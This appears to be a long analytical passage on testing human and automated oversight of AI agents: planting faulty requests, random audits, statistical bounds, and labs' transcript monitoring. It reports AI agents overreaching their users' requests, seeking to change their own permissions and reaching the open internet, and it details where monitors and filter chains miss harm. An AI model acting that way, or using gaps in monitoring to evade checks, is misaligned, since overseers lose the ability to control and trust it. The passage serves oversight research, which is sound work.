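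The model is also unreliable for new kinds of request. If an agent asks for the first time to change its own permissions, the model has no relevant past decisions to learn from, but the software will still produce a prediction. The desk should treat that prediction as a guess and send the request to a person.

### Consent and replacement

If a model is cheaper and more consistent than the reviewer, a company may be tempted to let it decide. Goldberg endorses an earlier suggestion that a person should be "replaced by his own strategy" once researchers have captured it. Wu and colleagues propose an assistant that makes permission decisions for users, because constant prompts would tire them. They accept that people may still need to decide the less certain cases.

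Replacing a reviewer with a model of their decisions is reasonable for people managing their own data, but riskier when the company relies on the reviewer as a safeguard. An attacker could learn what the model always approves, and no person would be there to notice an unfamiliar danger. If the model's decisions are good, the company can adopt it as an automatic rule and test it as software, but shouldn't describe the result as human review.

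Replacing reviewers with a model would also mean that later models learn from an earlier model's decisions. An investigator could then infer nothing about a person's judgment from agreement between the models. Each decision record should therefore show whether a person or a model made the decision.

Reviewers should have a say before a company builds a model of them. Participants in Park and colleagues' study gave informed consent for only academic use of their data, although three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells this kind of simulation. Zambrano replaced the French judges' names with pseudonyms to comply with privacy law. A reviewer who agreed to let the desk keep records for investigating incidents has not agreed to a model that could rank them or keep doing their job after they leave. The desk should ask separately for that permission, let reviewers see and dispute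 predictions about them, and agree with them on when to delete the model.

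## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A model of reviewer 14 can predict which requests the reviewer will approve, but some of those approvals may be mistakes. To find out whether reviewers notice harmful requests, the desk can create requests that it knows are harmful, put them in the queue and count how many the reviewers stop.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves out

If 97% of requests are safe, then approving 97% of them may be exactly right. In the invented example only 1% are harmful, so perfect reviewers would approve 99%. The number of refusals depends on two rates at once:

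refusals = harmful requests × catch rate + harmless requests × false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that reviewers refuse. With 200 harmful requests among the month's 20,000, the desk's 600 refusals could come from reviewers with very different accuracy.

| Catch rate | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 400 | 2.0% |
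| 50% | 100 | 500 | 2.5% |
| 3% | 6 | 594 | 3.0% |
| 0% | 0 | 600 | 3.0% |

The reviewers in the third row refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often, so they could do as well by refusing 3% of requests at random.

A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users for approval before it runs commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Users can also turn off prompts for certain commands, which removes those prompts from the count. Someone who does this only for harmless commands will have a lower approval rate afterwards without having become more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that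 repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

### How to plant errors

1. Choose faults that could really happen, starting with past incidents and justified refusals. The desk could copy a genuine backup request and change the destination to an outside account. Two experienced people with plenty of time should first confirm that the screen shows enough to catch the fault. If they can't catch it, the fault tests the screen and not the reviewer.
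2. Add harmless requests that look equally alarming, such as a transfer to an outside account that the policy allows. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing anything unusual.
3. Set the frequency. One hundred planted faults a month would make up about 0.5% of the queue. That is enough for a rough catch rate for the whole desk, but ten per reviewer are too few to judge anyone.
4. Hide them among real requests, as in a repeat test. They should arrive at random times and use the agents' usual wording. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, advises keeping test sets secret and changing them regularly, because an adversary who learns their contents can prepare for them.
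5. Prevent harm. The software must discard an approval instead of acting on it, and any customer records should be fictional. Someone must also be ready to step in if a reviewer reports the request to the security team.
6. Tell the reviewer soon after the decision, because silence would suggest that the request was safe.
7. Report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate together, for each kind of fault.

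A small experiment shows why the last step matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the required actions, a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

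The 59.6% catch rate combines very different results. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, which many users might have welcomed, the catch rate would have been about 68%. A desk could also raise its catch rate by planting easier faults.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

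Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test. In August, the company was about to let an automated classifier decide on most actions in place of the user, and wanted to know whether this would be at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

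The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

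On these figures, a person checking every command the classifier allowed would have caught only six of the 116 dangerous ones, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the ones it missed were also harder for people to catch.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same.

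Anthropic presents its production data as further evidence that approving prompts becomes a reflex. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. They may well read plans more carefully, but a plan is also more likely to differ from what the user wanted, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. The comparison has the same weakness as any use of approval rates to measure vigilance. Planting faults in both plans and prompts would be a better test.

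The company also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### How far the 13.6% applies elsewhere

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to read a prompt than a developer whose own files are at risk, and less idea of which commands are normal for the project. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

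Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. If they refused ordinary prompts about as often as Claude Code's users do, 3% of the time, then catching 13.6% of dangerous commands shows some ability to tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones. The 5% they caught late in long sessions would be barely better than refusing at random. This comparison is rough because the testers and the users are different groups of people.

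The two rates in the fall from 17% to 5% also come from different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but a better test would plant several commands at random points in each session and follow the same people over time.

Reviewers can also miss a planted error when they are paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that approval prompts often show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so missing information may explain few of the misses in its study. It could explain many of those at the review desk, where the owner's name was in a closed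 panel.

Anthropic ran the study to justify a change to its own product. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wanted independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions. The planted-command test is simple enough for other companies to repeat. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is consistent with the study if people who expect danger read more carefully than the testers did.

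### Rare faults are easier to miss

Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers. The two studies used different faults and different people, but faults were also more frequent in Yan's experiment, where more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

Psychologists have studied this rare-target effect since the 2000s, mostly by asking people to search pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Harmful requests also make up 1% of all requests at the invented desk.

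*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to say that no target was there, but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from other things. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

Researchers separate these two things with a measure of sensitivity:

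d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of harmless ones. That gives a d′ of 0.52 + 2.05, or about 2.6. A second reviewer catches 90% and refuses 10% of harmless requests, which also gives about 2.6. The two are about equally good at spotting harm, but the second refuses more readily. If the whole desk worked like the second reviewer rather than the first, it would stop 40 more harmful requests a month and refuse 1,584 more harmless ones. The extra refusals might be worthwhile for irreversible transfers of customer data but not for routine file changes.

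Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because the rarity of what they're looking for affects them all in the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's labels usually reduced errors. But in one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one, and pooling their labels raised the miss rate.

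Planted faults make faults less rare, so they might also make reviewers better at catching real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment the researchers added 50 planted targets, 80% of them one letter and 20% the other. The share of real targets that students caught rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted more often and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the second rise could have been chance. In another experiment, a letter that the researchers never planted did not become easier to find. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted more often, which may explain these results.

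If the only errors a review desk planted were transfers to outside accounts, its reviewers might get better at noticing those transfers but no better at noticing an agent that changes its own permissions. The desk's measured catch rate would then rise more than its overall ability to stop harm. That rate would also apply only while the desk kept planting errors.

Becker and colleagues recommend telling people at once when they miss a planted target, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search made the rare-target effect stronger. This is probably because, when targets are rare, feedback on every search mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. The desk should therefore give reviewers feedback on planted faults, but not on every harmless approval.

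Planted errors are better established for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback was the only one of seven attempted remedies that worked, and that it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

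### When an AI recommends an answer

Reviewers who receive advice from an AI can also miss its mistakes because of automation bias, which was a problem long before language models. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

A planted error can test for this if the error is in the AI's advice. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an extreme version of such a test, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, and the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

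All of the AI's answers in the last block were wrong, so the physicians must have rejected at least 58% of them. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, which probably made the cases harder. To tell how much of the fall was due to automation bias, we would need to know how well the physicians would have done on the same cases without any AI. Most of them also did not report that the system had stopped working, which was a clearer failure.

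A common remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Ghanem recommends this, arguing that reviewers who see the AI's answer first tend to repeat its mistakes, and cites an experiment in which judging first reduced over-reliance. It did not help in the heart-sound study. Neely reports that physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

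It is too early to conclude that judging first does harm. The study was small, it tested a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Neely also notes that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. But the result is a good reason not to assume the remedy works. The desk could test it by asking reviewers for a first judgment on a random half of its planted faults and comparing the catch rates.

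A first judgment is useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because it records what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice. If a reviewer refuses a planted transfer, then approves it after seeing the assistant recommend approval, the desk knows that the reviewer recognised the problem but deferred to the assistant. Without the first judgment, the desk couldn't distinguish this from failing to notice the problem. The method can't make a reviewer fully independent of the agent, because the request itself shows what the agent is trying to do. The desk can hide only the agent's stated reason and any recommendation from an assistant.

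### Fake threats in airport luggage

Airports have used planted errors for many years. A system called threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags as security officers screen them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this exposes officers to threats more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance. Under European rules, officers at many airports who catch too few fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

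Officers caught 88% of the fakes at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, and earlier studies reported rates of about 80% to 90%. Searching is the officers' main task, they know that fakes will appear, and they soon learn whether they caught one. A programmer approving commands is trying to finish something else. The contrast with Anthropic's 13.6% suggests that reviewers with no other job could do much better than users who approve their own agent's actions, though spotting a gun on an X-ray may also be easier.

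The fakes may also be easier to catch than real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the doctored images, and 34% looked unrealistic. Some showed a threat that seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat that nobody would place so openly, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it added to a bag.

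The researchers conclude that the catch rate for fakes probably overstates the catch rate for real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing officers, because those who caught more fakes also did better in a separate certification test. The desk could likewise trust planted faults more readily for comparing screen layouts than for estimating how many real faults get through.

### The coincident-failure ratio

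Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio compares how reviewers handle the two kinds of fault:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the AI's own faults / miss rate on independently planted faults

The idea comes from research on whether separate safety checks fail independently. If they do, the share of an AI's outputs that are faulty and get past a reviewer should equal the share that are faulty times the reviewer's usual miss rate. Ghanem divides the actual share by this prediction, using planted faults to estimate the usual miss rate. The share of faulty outputs appears in both and cancels out, leaving the formula above. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio above 1 indicates that the reviewer misses the AI's own faults more often than planted ones.

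Suppose the desk plants 300 faults over three months, during which its agents make 600 harmful requests of their own. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of fault | Planted | Planted faults missed | Agents' own | Agents' own faults missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion without a backup | 200 | 20 (10%) | 120 | 12 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Transfer to a stranger, labelled "backup" | 100 | 70 (70%) | 480 | 336 (70%) | 1.0 |
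| All faults | 300 | 90 (30%) | 600 | 348 (58%) | 1.9 |

Reviewers stopped 210 of the 300 planted faults, so the desk would report a catch rate of 70%. But reviewers caught only 42% of the agents' own faults. The desk would expect 180 harmful requests to get through in three months based on the 70% rate, but 348 did.

In this example, reviewers catch the agents' mistakes as reliably as planted faults of the same kind, so the ratio for each kind is 1. The overall ratio is 1.9 because the desk planted mostly deletions, which are easy to spot, while the agents mostly made bad transfers. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of fault. Here, the desk could then see that it needs to change its mix of planted faults.

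A ratio above 1 within one kind of fault is more worrying. If reviewers missed 403 of the agents' 480 transfers, or 84%, the ratio for transfers would be 1.2. The agents might be giving more convincing reasons than the staff who wrote the planted requests, or the planted requests might look artificial, as the airport images sometimes did. Copying the agents' wording more closely in the planted requests would help show which explanation is right.

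The ratio is uninformative when reviewers miss nearly everything. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of planted commands, so even if they had missed all of an agent's own dangerous commands, the ratio would have been only 1.16. The desk should therefore always report the ratio alongside the two miss rates.

Automated reviewers can have the same problem. Anthropic's tests found that an earlier version of its classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Here too, part of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of fault, because the artificial cases were all data leaks and the real ones were not.

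The desk can count the planted faults its reviewers missed, because it knows where it put them. It has to re-examine a random sample of ordinary approvals to estimate how many of the agents' own faults got through.

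## Auditing a random sample of decisions

To audit past approvals, someone decides a random sample of them again, and the desk compares the new decisions with the original ones.

### How to run the audit

1. Define the population. The desk might choose the 19,400 requests its reviewers approved last month, and count an approval as an error if the screen showed enough to justify refusing. Refusals need a separate audit, because a wrong refusal does a different kind of harm. So do any requests that the software approved by itself.
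2. Draw at random. Number every approval and let a random number generator choose. Someone outside the desk should run the generator once, so that nobody can redraw the sample until it looks good.
3. Decide again, blind. Auditors see the stored screen and the policy, but not the original decision, the reviewer's name or what happened afterwards. Mix in some refusals that don't count towards the result. Otherwise the auditors will know that someone approved every case.
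4. Settle disagreements. When the auditor and the reviewer disagree, the auditor may be the one who is wrong. A third person should decide, without knowing whose answer is whose.
5. Estimate the error rate by dividing the errors by the number of cases.
6. State a bound, meaning the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result.

Auditors shouldn't know the desk's previous error rate either. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked short briefs written by another AI. When told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. People who expect few errors might also check less.

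The first step can go wrong without anyone noticing, because a list of decisions may be incomplete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges there. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging. An auditor who sampled from the classifier's log could not have picked any of those exchanges, and might have taken the lack of flags as a sign that nothing was wrong.

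### The rule of three

Suppose the auditors check *n* approvals and find no errors. If the true error rate is *q*, each randomly chosen approval is sound with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that all of them are sound is:

(1 − *q*)^*n*

To get a bound with 95% confidence, find the error rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives:

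*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. The exact value is *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The table applies the exact version to the desk, assuming that an auditor needs ten minutes per case.

| Approvals checked, all sound | Error rate is below | Bad approvals this still allows, out of 19,400 | Auditor time |
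|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 1,130 | 8 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 194 | 50 hours |
| 598 | 0.5% | 97 | 100 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 19 | 499 hours |

"95% confidence" means that if the error rate were at or above the bound, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below the bound.

A desk with a low error rate can also fail this test. If its true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 598 would still contain at least one error about 45% of the time. When auditors find errors, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One error in 598 cases therefore gives a bound of 0.8%, and the desk would need about 950 cases with no more than one error to bring the bound below 0.5%.

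The desk should choose the sample size before it starts, and report whatever it finds. Starting with 598 cases and continuing to 950 only if one error turns up would give a bad desk two chances to pass. If the true error rate were exactly 0.5%, the chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

Lijo applies the rule to a related question, which is when people can stop checking an AI's drafts. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile below this error rate:

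minutes needed on average to find an error / (minutes an error costs if missed − minutes it takes to repair if found)

If it takes 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that was missed, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors before relying on the AI for that kind of task. If a missed error took 6,000 minutes to deal with, as a leak of customer records easily could, they would have to check nearly 3,600 drafts.

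### Rare and severe errors

In a simple random sample, an approval that leaked a customer table is no more likely to be audited than one that misnamed a folder. Suppose only 400 of the month's 19,400 approvals send customer data outside the company, and 20 of those are mistakes. A random sample of 600 approvals would include about 12 of the 400, and would miss all 20 mistakes more than half the time.

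The desk can instead divide the approvals into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. These figures are invented.

| Kind of approval | Approvals | Audited | Errors found | Approvals each audited case represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaves the company | 400 | 200 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Other transfers and deletions | 3,000 | 200 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
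| Routine file changes | 16,000 | 200 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 19,400 | 600 | 13 | | 130 |

The estimated overall error rate is 0.67%, or 130 errors in 19,400 approvals. This comes from multiplying the errors found in each group by the number of approvals each audited case represents, then adding the results. Dividing the 13 errors by the 600 audited cases would give 2.2%, which is far too high because the auditors deliberately looked where errors were common.

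The overall estimate is less precise than one from a simple random sample of 600 would be. A single error found among the routine changes accounts for 80 of the 130 estimated errors, and the audit could easily have found none or two. In return, the desk has a fairly good estimate for the transfers that could do the most harm. To get a precise overall rate as well, it would need to audit more of the routine changes.

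The desk could go further and give each approval its own chance of selection, based on a risk score. A sampled approval that had a 50% chance would count as two, and one that had a 1% chance would count as 100. Every approval would need some chance of selection, since weighting can't make up for cases the auditors could not have drawn.

Some errors are so rare that a random sample is likely to miss them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Automated tools flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. The company did not find one January incident until August. If ten of the 481 million transcripts recorded such incidents, a random sample of a million would miss all ten about 98% of the time. A company has to search for errors like these, but a search that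 finds none doesn't put an upper limit on how often they occur.

### When the auditor can be wrong

The calculations so far assume that auditors always recognise an error. But at the desk, the reference judgment (the answer used to decide whether an audited decision was right) is itself a person's opinion.

Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and an auditor catches 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 2% of the sound ones as wrong. In 10,000 decisions, the auditor would report 80 of the 100 errors and 198 of the 9,900 sound decisions. The reported error rate would be 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate, and about seven in ten of the reported errors would be false.

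With *e* for the true error rate, *c* for the auditor's catch rate and *f* for the share of sound decisions the auditor wrongly faults, the general formula is:

reported rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Rearranging it gives the true rate:

*e* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Here that is (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 1%.

The correction works only if the desk knows *c* and *f* well. If it believed *f* was 2.5% when it was really 2%, the formula would give 0.36% instead of 1%, and a slightly larger mistake would give a negative error rate. Estimating *f* to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 decisions known to be sound. (The desk can estimate *c* with planted errors.)

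Having a panel settle disagreements makes the correction much less sensitive to errors in *f*. If the panel clears nine in ten of the decisions the auditor wrongly faulted, and confirms all the real errors, *f* falls from 2% to 0.2%. Overestimating *f* by a quarter would then change the estimate only from 1% to 0.94%. The panel should also review a random sample of cases on which the auditor and the reviewer agreed, because otherwise it would never see the errors they both missed.

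Even when an audit finds no errors, its sample size must allow for errors the auditors missed. If auditors catch only 80% of errors, the desk needs 748 cases with no errors found, instead of 598, to show that the error rate is below 0.5%.

The formula gives too low an error rate when the auditor and the reviewer miss the same kinds of errors. The 80% catch rate came from a test on some set of errors, but the errors in the audit have already got past a reviewer. Suppose half of them are transfers to strangers' accounts, with the owner's name in a closed panel that neither reviewers nor auditors open. The auditor would catch none of these and 80% of the rest, or 40% overall. The reported rate would be 2.4%, which the formula would convert to 0.5%, half the true rate. If all the errors were of this kind, the corrected rate would be about zero. A larger sample wouldn't fix the estimate, but it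 would make the desk more confident in it.

Auditors can avoid repeating some of a reviewer's errors if they have evidence the reviewer lacked. For example, they could look up who owns each account instead of relying on the screen the reviewer saw. This would show how many harmful requests were approved, but not whether the reviewer could have known they were harmful, so the desk should record both whether each request was harmful and whether the reviewer could have known. The desk could also ask a security specialist to judge part of the sample, though people with different training may still make some of the same mistakes.

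Tests of automated reviewers have the same difficulty. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after responding. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The reference judgments came from another AI system, so if both systems overlook some kind of misuse, those conversations don't count as misses.

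### How much agent activity people read

AI companies run far more agents internally than people could watch, so they use AI monitors to read the transcripts (records of what each agent did) and flag suspicious ones. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, collected the published figures in November 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

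Pistillo and colleagues take the 100,000 from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026 according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). The 50 comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but one or two in every thousand are flagged. This implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read between 0.00005% and 0.0001%.

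Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's March 2026 post, *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*, that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the company's internal coding sessions were escalated for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's counts escalations while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people read, and they cover different months and different kinds of work.

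Both figures also leave out some activity, since Anthropic's covers only its most-used internal platform and OpenAI monitors most deployment settings but not all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that this monitoring later expanded to most other internal use of frontier agents, which would change the population its figure describes. The figures include only dedicated safety review. Engineers also check an agent's work when they read code they asked it to write, so some of the remaining activity still gets human review.

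### Fifty chosen cases and fifty random ones

The 50 transcripts are what rem(ains after automated filtering and AI summarisation. If there were 50 harmful transcripts one week and 5,000 the next, and the filters passed 50 of them to reviewers each week, the reviewers would see the same number both times. They can judge how good the filters' final selection is, but they can't put an upper limit on the harm in the other 50 to 100 million transcripts, because those had no known chance of being in the sample.

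A random sample of 50 transcripts would give a valid but weak bound on the share that are harmful. If all 50 were harmless, the upper bound would be 5.8%, which could still be millions of transcripts a week.

Filtering makes sense if the aim is to find harm rather than to measure it. In 2025, Anthropic argued that summaries combined with open-ended triage allow "efficient, targeted human review". Its system was meant to detect misuse by customers, but the argument also applies to internal agents. The figures from Zhang and colleagues show how large the benefit could be. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 78% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 7% of the flagged transcripts would be harmful, so a reviewer would find three or four on average by reading 50 of them, but would usually find none by reading 50 random transcripts.

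Besides the 50 chosen transcripts, reviewers could read 299 drawn at random each week from the flags that the later filters discarded. At ten minutes each, the random sample would take about 50 hours a week. If all 299 were harmless, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the discarded flags, or about 1,000 a week, were harmful. The same sample would be less useful for the 50 million transcripts that the monitors never flagged, because 1% of those is 500,000.

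OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before human response, ranging from probes of the model's internal activity to automated investigation. It also lists audits of current internal traffic as one way the company evaluates the system. To interpret such an audit, an outsider would need to know which layer the sample came from, how many transcripts it contained and who judged them.

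### Testing the whole chain

Because a random sample gives little information about very rare harm, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting errors across all agent activity. Their measure, end-to-end detection efficacy, is based on the share of planted errors that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss.

A chain of fairly good safeguards can have a poor overall catch rate. In an invented example, monitors cover 90% of activity and flag 90% of the planted flaws they see. Later filters keep half of those flags, and people recognise 80% of the flaws that reach them. The whole chain catches 32% of the planted flaws (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8), although a company could truthfully advertise a monitor that flags 90% of the flaws it sees. The weakest stage here is the filtering between the monitor and the person, and companies have reported least on that stage.

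*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes this criticism of both companies. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of those get through the later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees flagged independently, but this would not show that the monitor catches subtle cases if employees noticed only obvious ones. GovAI wants companies to report the share of activity they monitor, the share of artificial attacks that reach people, the share of those that people escalate, and the delay before detection.

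Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at the end of these chains. They note that Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its summarisation and human review steps, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Such tests are feasible in other fields. US clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

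End-to-end detection measures the chance that a harmful action gets caught, whereas a random audit estimates how many harmful actions got through. A company could catch 95% of planted flaws and still let through thousands of harmful actions if its agents attempted enough of them. The measured detection rate also depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones. Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted flaws to overstate real detection somewhat, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

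### The capacity limit

Every audit and every review uses someone's time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of cases in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each case needs for a proper review, and *C* is the reviewer time available. The desk's ten reviewers have just over four minutes for each of 20,000 requests. If the agents send 40,000 requests, reviewers must leave half unread or spend half as long on each.

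The desk may not notice the damage, because it counts only the errors it catches. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. At 20,000 requests a month, reviewers who catch half of the harmful ones stop 100 and miss 100. If volume doubles and they catch only a quarter, they still stop 100 but miss 300. Naito cites evidence of a similar effect among patent examiners. After promotions that gave them less time for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

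Hiring more people helps only for a while if the work keeps growing at a compound rate. Naito calculates that doubling capacity would delay overload by 2.6 years if the load grew by 30% a year, and proposes limiting how much work enters review. The analysis is theoretical and concerns fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone may submit. A company that runs its own agents is in a better position because it can limit how many requests they send.

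A sudden incident can exceed reviewers' capacity much faster. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 flags arriving at once, which people would need nearly two years to read at 50 a week, though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency. People also need time to act on a flag. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

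Reviewers can ask AI to do the reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hack involving OpenAI's agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one million tokens each, one person would need roughly 68,000 hours to read them all. METR used AI instead, which cost around $400,000, but its investigators worried that the AI's account of the agents might be false. Someone would have to check a random sample of the AI's findings by hand to find out how often it was wrong.

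The rule of three makes auditing a random sample practical, because the required sample size hardly depends on the number of requests. About 598 cases without an error are enough to show an error rate below 0.5%, whether the desk handles 20,000 requests or 50 million. But an error rate of 0.5% means 100 errors in 20,000 requests and 250,000 in 50 million. If the company wants to show that there are fewer than 100 errors, the sample has to grow in proportion to the volume, to about 1,200 cases for 40,000 requests and 1.5 million for 50 million. At ten minutes a case, auditing 1.5 million cases would take 250,000 hours.
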